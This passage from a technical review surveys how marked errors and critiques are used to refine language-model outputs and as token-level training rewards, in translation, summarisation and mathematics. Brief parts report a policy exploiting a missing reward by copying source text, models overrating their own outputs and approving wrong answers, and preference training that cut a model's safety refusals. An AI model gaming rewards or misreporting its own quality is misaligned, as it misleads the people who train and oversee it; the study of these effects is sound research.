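The advantage over the first output is far too large to be due to chance, although one revision in six was worse than the translation it replaced. The advantage over feedback with a score, about 153 wins to 126 losses, is less certain, because a gap that wide would arise about one time in ten if the two methods were equally good. Only one person judged each pair, so agreement between raters is unknown.

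Better marks might not have helped much, since professional annotators' marks improved MetricX by only 0.2 to 0.3 points more than the detector's marks did. A mark may have led PaLM 2 to revise the whole sentence. If so, the main limit would be how well it revises, not how complete the marks are.

The results also depend on the model. With Mixtral, an open model from Mistral, a plain request to improve raised the score of English-German translations from 77.9 to 80.1, and marked errors raised it to 81.2. The same request had made PaLM 2's translations worse, but those started at 83.1. Vague instructions seem riskier when the text is already good.

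### Correcting facts in summaries

Wadhwa and colleagues designed the Detect, Critique, Refine method for summaries that contradict their source but may need only one or two changes. MiniCheck finds the faulty sentences, and a critic model explains what is wrong with them. A third model then receives the whole summary and all the critiques at once, so that its edits fit together, with an instruction to change as little as possible. Unlike LLMRefine, the method makes one pass and has no rule for rejecting a revision.

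The critics and editors were 7- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models fine-tuned on examples written by GPT-4, which also compared the summaries before and after revision. When the fine-tuned Llama 3 revised the summaries selected by MiniCheck without critiques of their errors, it improved 9 per cent of the interview summaries. With critiques, it improved 17 per cent and made 1 per cent worse. On a second set, from the chat data set UltraChat, critiques raised the share of improved summaries from 3 to 14 per cent, while 4 per cent got worse.

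Explaining the errors helped more than only locating them. With an editor that was not fine-tuned, critiques that only identified the faulty span improved 13 per cent of interview summaries and 8 per cent of UltraChat summaries. Adding the reason and a suggested correction raised these figures to 16 and 18 per cent. In 50 inspected revisions per model, the fine-tuned Llama 3 carried out 96 per cent of the suggestions, GPT-4 92 per cent and the fine-tuned Llama 2 only 69 per cent.

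GPT-4's revisions had won slightly more often without MiniCheck, perhaps because its critiques were more accurate without it. On summaries with human-written explanations of the errors, GPT-4 identified the error the human had described in 76 per cent of cases when it examined every sentence, but in 61 per cent when it saw only the sentences MiniCheck had flagged. The fine-tuned Llama 3 critic did so in 1 per cent of cases on its own and 58 per cent after MiniCheck. A separate detection step therefore helps most when the critic is weak.

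### Correcting translations from stronger models

Other groups applied marked errors to translation. *LangMark* (2025) describes a 2024 study by Ki and Carpuat in which error annotations helped both prompted and fine-tuned language models edit translations. It also describes later work in which translations are edited only if their estimated quality falls below a threshold.

As translation systems improved, they left less to correct. WMT (2025) set a task in which systems received a source text, a translation, a quality score and marked errors, and had to improve the translation with as few changes as possible. One sample item was an Icelandic translation with a score of 41, a major error near the beginning and a minor one later. The main measure was the change in score from COMETKiwi, which scores a translation from its source without a reference translation, normally from 0 to 1. Lavie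 and colleagues report the results on 6,000 translations into six languages.

| System | Method | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| SurreyPAI-S1 | Retranslates with an open model chosen according to the quality score | +0.020 |
| Phrase-S1 | Reasons about corrections and improves fluency, ignoring the marks | +0.003 |
| Baseline | Gemma 3 27B corrects the marked errors | 0.000 |
| Baseline | Gemma 3 27B retranslates from scratch | 0.000 |
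| Pacifico | Explains the marked errors, then corrects them | −0.006 |
| Phrase-S3 | Corrects errors only, ignoring the marks | −0.006 |
| Phrase-S2 | Improves fluency, ignoring the marks | −0.010 |
| SurreyPAI-S2 | Replaces marked words with blanks and fills them in | −0.011 |

None of the three systems that edited marked spans improved the average score. The winning system wrote new translations instead, but its gain was small. By the organisers' calculation, two translation systems need to differ by about 0.048 on COMETKiwi before there is an 80 per cent chance that human ratings will show a significant difference. The winner's output also became slightly less similar to the reference translations in characters and words, although its score on a measure of meaning rose a little.

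Lavie and colleagues attribute the poor results mainly to the quality of the original translations, most of which came from language models for the first time in this task. Almost every system made gains on Icelandic, which fits this explanation. Inaccurate error marks may also have contributed, since the baseline used marks from xCOMET-XL, whose F1 in that year's detection task averaged 12 per cent. The results are therefore weak evidence of what a good editor could do with accurate marks. WMT's evaluation tasks for 2026 do not include correction.

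In *Diagnose, Then Repair*, Wang and Wu (2026) obtained larger gains on e-commerce texts at Amazon. Claude 3.5 Sonnet translated 5,000 English segments into each of six languages, and Claude Opus 4.5 marked the errors. A separate model, usually Claude Sonnet 4.5, then edited the translation. Under what Wang and Wu call an edit contract, the evaluator had to give specific guidance on each error, and the editor had to link every change to a numbered error. The evaluator could also receive similar segments with approved translations, retrieved from the company's archive. COMET-22, which compares a translation with a reference, scored the results as follows.

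| Method | German | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| First translation | 86.39 | 87.76 |
| Separate editor, basic MQM prompt | 86.47 | 87.97 |
| With rubric and edit contract | 86.57 | 88.86 |
| With retrieved translations as well | 89.93 | 90.80 |
| Opus 4.5 marks and edits in one call, full prompt | 89.38 | 88.70 |

The retrieved translations seem to matter much more than separating the evaluator from the editor, although Wang and Wu emphasise the benefit of separation. The translations account for 3.36 of the 3.54 points gained in German. With the basic prompt, a single call to Opus 4.5 scored slightly higher in German (86.51) than the separate editor. With the full prompt, the single call beat every separate editor in French, Italian and Japanese, though only narrowly in French.

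The retrieved examples and the references came from the same archive, whose segments share much of their vocabulary. Some of the gain in COMET-22 therefore probably reflects a closer match to the company's usual wording, which is useful to the company but isn't the same as correcting mistranslations. COMETKiwi, which doesn't use references, rose by 1.84 points in German but fell by 1.65 in Italian and 0.99 in Japanese.

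### When good text gets worse

Wang and Wu also sent the edited German translations to a second editor. Compared with the first round, the translations scored lower with five of the seven models tried as second editor, the same with one, and 0.14 points higher with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The largest drop was 1.86 points, with GPT-OSS 120B, an open OpenAI model that had found remaining errors in only 5 per cent of the segments. If the score is an average over all segments, the few it edited lost about 36 points each, which would suggest broken output more than clumsy wording.

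Further rounds usually helped in LLMRefine, which seems to contradict this result, but its detector marks the current text again in every round. Wang and Wu ran the evaluator only once, so their second editor still had the marks from the original translation and had to judge whether the first editor had dealt with them. Even when Xu and colleagues accepted every revision in LLMRefine, five rounds beat one on three of the four translation sets, so fresh marks may matter more than being able to reject a revision.

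Refinement can make many outputs worse if the model is weak or the feedback is of the wrong kind. Wadhwa and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B, used as both critic and editor without fine-tuning, improved 2 per cent of the UltraChat summaries and made 32 per cent worse. In another test, Llama 3 edited interview summaries using critiques from SelFee 13B, a model trained to comment on general quality. The edits improved 12 per cent of the summaries and made 31 per cent worse. When GPT-4 edited with the same critiques, 19 per cent improved and 10 per cent got worse, so a stronger editor can limit the harm from poor feedback to some extent.

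Editing models also tend to change more than they need to. In *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 revised its own literary translations and changed about a quarter of the words in Czech and German and a fifth in Japanese. The model's confidence in each word when it first translated the text predicted these changes no better than chance, and other language models showed the same pattern. This suggests general rewriting rather than the targeted correction a human editor would make, though it doesn't prove that the edits missed the errors, because a model can be confident and wrong.

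### Revise one text or sample many?

Reranking is the main alternative to refinement. A model writes several outputs, an evaluator scores each one, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The evaluator doesn't have to locate or explain errors, and there is no editing step that could make a good output worse. In *Quality Estimation Reranking for Document-Level Translation* (2025), the COMET-22 score of ALMA-7B, a translation model, rose from 72.6 to 74.8 when COMETKiwi chose between two candidates, to 76.8 with eight and to 77.7 with 32. COMETKiwi and COMET-22 are related models, which may inflate the gain, but two other measures also rose.

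Xu and colleagues describe refinement as complementary to reranking and did not compare the two. Wadhwa and colleagues note that researchers often compare refinement with extra sampling for computer programs, but their own study took the first response as given, because it may take a lot of compute to generate or have to meet other requirements. The evidence for refinement at equal compute is therefore mostly indirect.

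*Quit While You're Ahead* (2026) points out that reranking normally generates and scores every candidate, even when fewer would do. Choosing between two candidates takes two generations and two evaluations per text. One round of LLMRefine on the Chinese-English test set took 1.22 generations per text on average, because most translations were never revised. But a reranker can also save generations by resampling only when the detector flags a text, and *Quit While You're Ahead* proposes a method for deciding when to stop for each source. The fair comparison is therefore between one guided revision of a flagged text and one new sample from the same source.

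The two WMT baselines come close to that test because both used Gemma 3 27B once per text. They tied, with an average change of zero, but the guided corrections altered much less text. Unlike a reranker, neither baseline chose between the old and new versions.

Refinement should have the greatest advantage over repeated sampling in long texts with several independent errors. Suppose a translation has 20 sentences and the model gets each one right 80 per cent of the time. A single sample has a 1.2 per cent chance of being error-free, and ten samples give an 11 per cent chance that at least one is. Now suppose an evaluator marks every faulty sentence, and each revision corrects 80 per cent of them without changing the correct sentences. After two revisions, the chance of an error-free translation is 85 per cent, with three generations instead of ten.

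This advantage depends on revisions leaving correct sentences unchanged. If each revision spoils 5 per cent of them, the chance that every sentence is correct after two revisions is only 28 per cent, and further rounds can never raise it above 30 per cent unless some rule rejects bad revisions. The advantage also disappears if the developer can sample and rank each sentence separately, since three attempts per sentence would give the same 85 per cent. For single sentences, refinement beats resampling only if the feedback makes a correct revision more likely than a correct fresh attempt. That is plausible when the model makes the same mistake in nearly every sample, or when the evaluator has information that the model lacks, such as Amazon's approved translations. In the second case, however, the developer could give the model that information before it writes the first version.

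Detailed evaluation can take longer than the revision itself. In a sample of 50 segments, Wang and Wu found that Opus 4.5 took an average of 14.3 seconds to mark the errors, while Sonnet 4.5 took 3.3 seconds to edit them. A reranker with a small scoring model could use the evaluation time to consider more candidates. Another option is to send doubtful texts to a larger model. *Translate Smart, not Hard* (2025) reports that, with the Tower-v2 family of translation models, passing selected texts from the 7-billion-parameter model to the 70-billion-parameter one gave better translations with less computation than reranking the smaller model's outputs.

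Developers can also combine reranking and refinement. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) has a judge rank N candidates in N rounds, with each candidate appearing once in every position to cancel position bias. The judge then sees all the candidates again, so it can use the strengths and mistakes of the others to correct the winner if necessary. The paper reports that the judge reasoned more attentively when it ranked and corrected in separate steps. With five candidates, the procedure takes five generations, five rankings and a final correction.

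## How can marked errors become a training signal?

Refinement uses marked errors to repair one text and then discards the marks. Training a model on those marks might stop it from making similar errors in later texts. But GRPO trains on one score per response and DPO on a preference between two responses, so both lose the location of the errors.

Suppose the policy writes four translations of one sentence. Three have no errors, and the fourth is ten tokens long, with a major mistranslation at tokens 4 and 5. If a major error subtracts 5 points, the scores are 0, 0, 0 and −5, and GRPO gives the flawed translation an advantage of −1.73. All ten tokens receive that value, so training penalises the eight correct tokens as much as the two wrong ones. Determining which tokens caused the low score is called credit assignment.

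A span-level reward can penalise only tokens 4 and 5. It can also apply the whole penalty at token 5, where the error ends, and let the reinforcement-learning algorithm propagate it to the earlier tokens. Tokens 1 to 3 then receive part of the penalty, since they may have led to the error, but tokens 6 to 10 do not.

| Training signal | Tokens 1–3 | Tokens 4–5 | Tokens 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score for the translation (GRPO) | −1.73 | −1.73 | −1.73 |
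| Penalty on each marked token | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| Penalty at the end of the span, passed back | −5 | −5 | 0 |

The last row shows the values before PPO subtracts its value model's prediction.

Sampling several responses already removes some of the penalty on correct tokens. If the three good translations begin with the same three tokens as the flawed one, their advantages of +0.58 each exactly cancel the flawed translation's negative advantage on those tokens. The penalty on tokens 6 to 10 doesn't cancel exactly, because those tokens follow different words in the good translations. Long responses rarely share more than an opening, so span-level feedback should help most in long texts with few errors.

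Researchers have used marked errors as rewards in reinforcement learning, in a loss that treats marked spans differently, and as a source of corrected texts for preference pairs.

### Rewards for each sentence and error type

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, introduced Fine-Grained RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They divided each response into segments, such as sentences, and trained a separate reward model for each type of error. The last token of a segment receives that segment's reward, so the reward at token t is

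r(t) = sum over error types k of [ w(k) · R(k, segment ending at t) ] − β · log[ π(token) / π_ref(token) ]

An error type contributes to the reward at t only if one of its segments ends there, and w(k) is its weight. PPO then trains the policy on these rewards.

Their experiment on toxic language isolates the effect of more precisely placed rewards. GPT-2 continued prompts that tend to elicit offensive text, and Perspective, a toxicity detector, scored the results from 0 to 1. One policy received a single reward at the end, while the other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the fall in toxicity since the previous sentence. If toxicity goes from 0 to 0.1, 0.6 and 0.5 over three sentences, the rewards are −0.1, −0.5 and +0.1. They add up to −0.5, which differs only by a constant from the single reward for the finished text, so both policies were trained towards the same objective.

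The researchers sampled four continuations per prompt and averaged the toxicity of the most toxic one across prompts. This average fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with a single reward for the whole text, and to 0.081 with a reward for each sentence. Sentence rewards also reduced fluency less. Perplexity, which is higher when a text is harder for another model to predict, rose from 9.58 to 11.75 with the single reward but only to 9.77 with sentence rewards. Sentence rewards made this difference even though the texts had at most 48 tokens and therefore few sentence boundaries.

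In longer answers to questions, annotators marked irrelevant or repetitive text, factual errors and missing information. They disagreed about exactly where the marked passages began and ended, but agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a factual error, so Wu and colleagues gave a separate reward for the factual accuracy of each sentence. They rewarded relevance for each clause and completeness once per answer. For comparison, the same annotators also chose between whole answers. Both tasks took roughly six minutes per question.

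On 200 test questions, raters preferred the policy trained with fine-grained rewards 30.5 per cent of the time and the one trained on preferences 24.5 per cent of the time, and the rest were ties. Chance would produce a gap that large more than one time in four. The evidence on completeness is stronger. The fine-grained policy won 19.5 per cent of those comparisons and lost 9.5 per cent, and raters also found fewer factual errors in its answers.

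Precise placement may not explain these gains, because the reward models also differed in accuracy. The model trained on overall preferences predicted the human choice 57.2 per cent of the time, slightly better than chance, while the completeness model was right 70.9 per cent of the time. Specific questions may have produced labels that were easier to learn.

Scoring each error type with its own reward also creates gaps that the policy can exploit. When the researchers removed the relevance reward, average answer length rose from 102 to 179 tokens as the policy copied from its source passages.

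### Rewards from error severities

Translation researchers already had detectors that could supply such rewards automatically. Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, ran xCOMET on each translation the policy wrote during training. They converted the severity of each marked error into a number and assigned that number to every token in the error's span.

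The choice of numbers made a large difference. The table shows five mappings and the resulting COMET-22 scores for NLLB, a 1.3-billion-parameter translation model, on English-French. Fine-tuning alone scored 86.01.

| Mapping | Correct | Minor | Major | Critical | COMET-22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 85.87 |
| MQM penalties | 0 | −1 | −5 | −25 | 85.97 |
| MQM values, reversed | 25 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 82.20 |
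| New mapping | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 87.17 |
| New values, reversed | −1 | −2 | −4 | −8 | 85.90 |

Only the new mapping improved on fine-tuning. In the ten-token example, it gives the wrong tokens, 4 and 5, a reward of 2 and the others 8. Even a wrong token gets a positive reward, and the policy learns to avoid it only because that reward is lower than PPO's value model predicts.

Ramos and colleagues attribute the result to gradual steps between the values. However, the reversed version of their mapping, which also changes by a factor of two at each step and still ranks correct tokens highest, didn't help. The sign of its rewards may matter, because a longer translation can have a higher total if every token's reward is positive, whereas negative rewards favour stopping early. The MQM penalties were designed for grading finished translations, and these results give little reason to expect them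 to work unchanged as rewards.

With the new mapping, the researchers compared token rewards with sentence rewards on English-German news and other texts from WMT 2024. They used NLLB and two language models, Tower (7 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (9 billion). The table gives COMET-22 scores.

| Training | NLLB | Tower | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 65.20 | 72.18 | 69.86 |
| xCOMET's ordinary sentence score | 65.50 | 72.73 | 70.82 |
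| One score computed from the marked errors | 65.40 | 72.41 | 70.39 |
| Reward for each token | 66.43 | 74.66 | 71.12 |

The last two rows both depend on xCOMET's error marks, so better detection can't explain the difference of 0.7 to 2.3 points. COMET-22 is related to xCOMET, though, and might share its biases. Human ratings were less consistent. On 200 short sentences from WMT 2018, one translator rated token rewards 0.1 points higher out of 100 and another rated them 1.5 points lower. On WMT 2024, with Tower, token rewards scored 2.3 points higher, and the difference grew with sentence length, as expected if credit assignment is harder in long texts.

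On English-French, token rewards slightly raised BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference translation, but lowered chrF, which counts shared character sequences, from 67.6 to 60.1. This drop is hard to reconcile with the other automatic results.

### A different loss for marked spans

Reinforcement learning needs an evaluator that can mark each new response. In *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, Zhang and colleagues instead trained directly on translations that professionals had already annotated for WMT. Their method, Training with Annotations (TWA), divides a translation into three parts.

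1. Before the first error, the model learns to reproduce the text, as in supervised fine-tuning.
2. Inside an error span, the model learns to make the span less likely.
3. After the first error, the model ignores all correct text.

For an error span, TWA multiplies the probabilities of its tokens to get p(span) and uses the unlikelihood loss

−w · log( 1 − p(span) )

where w is the error's MQM penalty, capped at 5. If tokens 4 and 5 have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, the span has a probability of 0.45 and the loss is 2.99. Lowering the first probability to 0.1 reduces the loss to 0.47, even if the second stays at 0.9.

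Zhang and colleagues give the example of a translation that ends in "disguise" when it should say "adversity". The word is split into the tokens "dis" and "guise". The loss needs to penalise only "dis", because "guise" is a sensible continuation once "dis" is there. The loss lowers a token's score in proportion to one minus its probability, so it acts five times as strongly on a token with a probability of 0.5 as on one with 0.9. It therefore hardly changes the score of an almost inevitable continuation like "guise".

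The loss also weakens as the span becomes unlikely. Minimising log p(span) instead would keep pushing the span's probability down even then, and it gave much worse results in both languages.

The researchers trained a 602-million-parameter translation model on about 28,000 annotated English-German translations and 31,000 Chinese-English ones. For DPO, they built preference pairs from the same translations by comparing total MQM penalties. They scored the results with MetricX-23 (lower is better) and COMET-20 (higher is better).

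| Training | English-German: MetricX | COMET | Chinese-English: MetricX | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 4.203 | 0.429 | 4.938 | 0.066 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.573 | 0.481 | 4.253 | 0.255 |
| DPO | 3.792 | 0.455 | 4.072 | 0.113 |
| TWA | 2.944 | 0.507 | 4.091 | 0.277 |

In an ablation on English-German, leaving the error tokens out of fine-tuning improved MetricX from 3.573 to 3.488, and penalising them improved it to 3.325. Also ignoring the text after the first error brought the largest gain, to 2.944. Training on that text would teach the model how to continue a mistake it should not make. However, ignoring it brought no benefit on Chinese-English.

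Fine-tuning only on error-free translations and human references came close to TWA, scoring 2.950 on English-German compared with 2.882 for TWA with the references added. Error marks may therefore help most when a data set contains few entirely correct texts.

People made all these marks on translations by other systems, so TWA was an offline method in this study. Zhang and colleagues tested whether Gemini 1.5 Pro could annotate their own model's translations. Its marks reached a character-level F1 of 19.1 per cent against professional annotations, with a precision of 14.3 per cent. An online version using Gemini's marks would therefore mostly have penalised text that the professional annotators had left unmarked.

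### Corrections as preference pairs

Pairing a corrected text with its original creates a preference pair that existing losses can use. Suppose both texts have ten tokens and differ only in tokens 4 and 5. The first three tokens have the same probabilities in both texts, so they cancel out of the DPO margin. The last five tokens are also the same but follow slightly different text, so they nearly cancel. Most of the margin therefore comes from the error and its correction, without any token-level reward.

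In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (December 2025), CH-Wang and colleagues made such pairs from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers to questions about restaurant reviews, news articles, Wikipedia pages and AI papers. Annotators highlighted what they liked or disliked in two answers to each question, gave reasons from a checklist and chose the better answer. The 277 annotated responses averaged 4.7 disliked spans and 0.5 liked ones.

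Llama then rewrote each response, correcting one disliked span at a time from left to right. This produced 1,303 edits. The researchers paired each edited version with the one before it, treating the newer version as the preferred response. They also tried pairing the original with the fully rewritten response, or with the version after the first edit.

Marking spans added little work. Annotating two responses took 455 seconds on average, 9 per cent more than the 419 seconds needed just to choose between them. Agreement on the choice was moderate, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement on exact spans and reasons was negligible. The researchers did not ask annotators to mark every fault, so two people could mark different spans and each accept the other's marks. Still, one person's marks evidently cover only some of a response's faults.

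The next table gives Elo ratings, which convert wins and losses between models into points. Four people made 263 comparisons on 40 prompts, and an evaluator based on GPT-4 made 2,898 on 138 prompts.

| Training | Pairs | Human Elo | Automatic Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1383 | 1355 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on full rewrites | – | 1377 | 1353 |
| Ordinary pairs of responses | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
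| First edits | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Full rewrites | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| Stepwise edits, reduced sample | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| All stepwise edits | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

Full rewrites led ordinary pairs by 147 points, which corresponds to winning 70 per cent of comparisons. The 22-point difference between full rewrites and all stepwise edits corresponds to only 53 per cent and is not statistically significant. With 277 pairs each, people rated stepwise edits 8 points higher than full rewrites, while the automatic evaluator rated them 15 points lower. Breaking the correction into small steps therefore brought no clear benefit when the number of pairs was equal.

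The variety of the edits seems to matter more. First edits and the reduced sample of stepwise edits each contain 277 single corrections, but first edits always address the earliest disliked span. First edits scored 95 points lower with human evaluators and 167 points lower with the automatic evaluator.

The researchers calculate that their protocol is more than nine times as fast per preference pair, because two annotated responses yield about ten pairs. This figure overstates the saving, as they partly acknowledge, because nearly five times as many stepwise pairs raised human Elo by only 14 points. A better argument for the protocol is that full rewrites did much better than ordinary pairs and took 9 per cent more annotation time. Unlike the model trained on ordinary pairs, the edit-based models first had supervised fine-tuning on the rewrites, but that step alone produced no gain.

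People marked all the spans in this study, and CH-Wang and colleagues leave automatic marking to future work. An automatic detector would make the marks cheaper, but if it marked correct text as an error, the needless rewrite that followed would count as an improvement in training.

### Why DPO can fail on nearly identical pairs

DPO sometimes broke down completely on the stepwise pairs, probably because its loss allows the preferred response's probability to fall. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this fall likelihood displacement and show that it is most likely when the two responses are similar.

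In the simplest example, each response is one word. After a model was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" often rose sharply. In OLMo-1B, a small open model, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01.

A simplified model shows how training on a preference can raise the score of the opposite answer. Suppose one number represents how affirmative each word is, with +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −1.2 for "Never". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves its internal state in the direction of their difference, +0.2. Each word's score then changes by its number times 0.2, so "Yes" gains 0.2, "No" loses 0.2 and "Never" loses 0.24. "No" is now further ahead of "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" has gained the most. The same can happen in real models, which use thousands of dimensions, when the preferred and rejected responses share most of their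 features.

The consequences can be serious. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with preference pairs to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. To find the responsible pairs, they add up the model's internal vectors for each response, giving H⁺ and H⁻, and compute

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − H⁺ · H⁺

A higher value means that the pair is more likely to cause displacement. Removing pairs with high values prevented the fall in refusals more effectively than adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss. This filtering suits ordinary preference data better than stepwise edits, because it removes similar pairs and so could discard most of the edits.

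CH-Wang and colleagues tried four losses for each kind of pair and chose the best on validation data. DPO was best for ordinary pairs, and APO-down was best for every kind of edit. APO-down is a version of anchored preference optimisation, which controls how the probability of each response changes as well as the gap between them. It lowers the probability of both responses, but lowers that of the rejected one further. Its success suggests that training on edits requires controlling displacement, but not necessarily preventing it completely.

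The other two candidates were APO-zero and DPO-Positive, which penalises the policy when the preferred response becomes less likely than under the reference model. Such changes to the loss seem to matter less for ordinary pairs. When Li compared 20 versions of DPO on grade-school mathematics, including DPO-Positive and an APO loss, none did significantly better than the original DPO.

### Automatic critiques during online training

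Several newer methods create fine-grained feedback automatically while the policy trains. *Text2Grad* (2025) converts written critiques into rewards for particular spans and updates the policy token by token. The paper reports better results on summarisation, programming and question answering than PPO with a single score. It also reports higher sample efficiency, but this measures only the number of training examples and leaves out the computation needed to write and process the critiques.

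In *Critique-GRPO* (2025), the policy answers a question, revises its answer using a critique, and learns from the revision in the same online run. According to the paper, this overcomes the plateaus of training with only numerical rewards. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) applies a similar idea to models that take actions. A critic describes in words how good an action is, a second prompt uses the description to propose a better action, and the policy learns from the improved version. The method assumes that critiques can be ranked, for example by how positive they are.

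These methods can train the policy even when all its own attempts fail, a case in which GRPO gives no training signal. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) applies this idea to models that learn to call software tools. When a call fails, a simulator writes a diagnosis, and the policy samples a new group of attempts to recover from the error. The paper also cites work by Deng and colleagues on a form of likelihood displacement in GRPO, where training suppresses valid reasoning steps because they occur in failed responses. The eight correct tokens in the translation example are penalised for the same reason.

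Learning from revisions can be difficult with clipped GRPO, which compares a response's current probability with its probability under the model that generated it. CH-Wang and colleagues could not compute the latter probability for their revised texts, so they ruled out GRPO. More generally, a revision written with a critique in the prompt may be very unlikely without the critique, so it can be as off-policy as text from another model.

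### Finer feedback at equal cost

A method that improves the policy more per update can still improve it less for the same compute if each update requires more. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. They divided each solution into six segments and estimated the chance of success at each of the five cuts by sampling four completions from each. A segment's reward was the change in that chance, much like the change in toxicity after each sentence in Fine-Grained RLHF.

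With Qwen2.5-1.5B and the same number of updates, segment rewards beat ordinary GRPO by 1.5 percentage points. But the extra continuations made up 91 per cent of all generated text, so with the same number of tokens, ordinary GRPO completed 584 updates and GRPO with segment rewards only 50. The table shows the difference in accuracy from ordinary GRPO when both use the same number of tokens.

| Source of the segment feedback | Equal generated tokens | Equal training time |
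|---|---|---|
| Four continuations per cut | −14.3 | −7.8 |
| Two continuations per cut | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| One continuation per cut | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| Learned critic, rewarding changes in predicted success | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Learned critic, subtracting predicted success from the final reward | +0.7 | −0.7 |

The learned critic predicts success from the model's internal state without generating text, but fitting it lengthened training by almost a quarter. In a separate study with longer solutions, Singh and colleagues gave every method as much training time as ordinary GRPO needed to use up its token budget. All four versions with segment feedback did worse than ordinary GRPO, the two closest by 1.1 points.

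They also found that well-directed rewards can hurt if they are too strong. In another set of runs, the segment rewards pointed in nearly the same direction as an independent estimate of the best update, but giving them a high weight lowered accuracy by 12.4 points compared with ordinary GRPO after the same number of updates. Ramos and colleagues' results with different severity mappings also suggest that the size of span-level rewards needs tuning.

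The compute result does not apply directly to marked errors in text, because an error detector reads a finished response and needs no continuations. Wu and colleagues report that using three reward models instead of one added only about 1 per cent to training time. A large language model that writes detailed critiques would need far more compute. Error marks may also contain information that a final score lacks, whereas the segment rewards in mathematics all derive from the same check of the final answer.

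Ramos and colleagues' comparison of token and sentence rewards comes closest to an equal-compute test of automatic error marks, because xCOMET evaluated the translations in both cases. But they stopped training when rewards levelled off instead of fixing the amount of computation in advance, and they used the same main settings for all three models. Tuning the baseline can matter as much as a new method. Singh and colleagues gained 1.7 points with one small model by choosing problems of suitable difficulty, but doubling the learning rate of ordinary GRPO gained about as much.

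## Can the model serve as its own evaluator?

Most of the feedback described so far came from people or a separate model. A language model could also evaluate its own text, which would save the cost of running another model. The main objection is that a model can't learn from errors it can't detect. If it mistranslates a word because it hasn't learned the word, it will probably miss the mistake when it checks the translation. The usual reply is that judging may be easier than writing, just as checking the solution to an equation takes less work than finding it.

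### Self-Refine

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) used the same model to answer a prompt, criticise the answer and rewrite it in response to the criticism, up to four times. Each new prompt includes the earlier versions and comments, along with examples of feedback that names a specific fault and suggests a specific change. In one case, the model wrote a program that added the numbers from 1 to n in a loop. It then criticised the loop as slow and suggested the formula n(n + 1)/2, which it used in its next program.

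The table shows GPT-4's results on six of the seven tasks, in per cent.

| Task | Measure | First answer | Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Comparisons won | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Reversing a review's sentiment | Comparisons won | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Inventing acronyms | Comparisons won | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Speeding up programs | Programs improved | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Writing with 20 to 30 required words | Coverage | 15.0 | 45.0 |
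| Grade-school mathematics | Problems solved | 92.9 | 93.1 |

Madaan and colleagues report an average gain of about 20 points, but this average combines two kinds of scores. The scores in the first three rows come from direct comparisons between the first and refined answers, so the 49-point difference in dialogue means that the refined answer was preferred about three-quarters of the time.

Missing words are easier to spot than errors in a mathematical argument, which can look convincing. ChatGPT's feedback on the mathematics problems was "everything looks good" in 94 per cent of cases, although it solved only 74.8 per cent of them. It must therefore have approved at least three-quarters of its wrong answers. When an outside source told the model which answers were wrong, the gain from refinement rose from almost nothing to more than 5 points.

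### How models overrate their own text

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, define self-bias as the average amount by which a model's score for its own text exceeds the true score. For translation, models marked their own errors on the scale from 0 to −25 that LLMRefine used. For the "true" scores, the researchers used BLEURT, a metric that compares a translation with a human reference, and rescaled it to match human ratings.

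They also report distance skewness, since errors in opposite directions can cancel in an average. It is 0 if over- and underestimates are symmetrical and higher, up to 1, if they are lopsided. A model that overrates one text by 8 points and underrates two others by 4 each has a self-bias of zero but a distance skewness of 0.25.

Six models translated 100 sentences from each of four languages, including Yoruba and Igbo, into English, then refined their translations over several rounds. Each model accepted a revision only if it scored the new version higher than the old one. Self-bias grew because the models' own scores rose while BLEURT scores improved little or not at all. One Yoruba sentence was about four-month-old mice that used to have diabetes. GPT-4's translation described "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes", and both GPT-4 and a human rater scored it −11. Two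 revisions made only small changes in wording, such as replacing "At this point" with "Presently". GPT-4 then gave its translation a perfect 0, while the human score was still −11.

A graduate student also rated a sample of 50 Yoruba translations for three of the models. By these ratings, self-bias grew over ten rounds from 8.1 to 14.6 points for GPT-4, from 9.6 to 17.6 for Gemini and from 19.6 to 21.9 for GPT-3.5. Translation quality did not measurably improve, although the text became more fluent and easier to understand according to an automatic metric.

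Some of this growth would occur even with an unbiased evaluator. Any evaluator makes random errors, and a rule that accepts only higher scores favours texts the evaluator happened to overrate. If these errors have a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest-scoring of 32 equally good translations will be overrated by about 10 points on average. When LLaMA2-7B chose the best of its own translations, its self-bias rose from 8.8 points with one candidate to 20.9 with 32. But selection can't explain the bias in the first translations, before the models had chosen anything.

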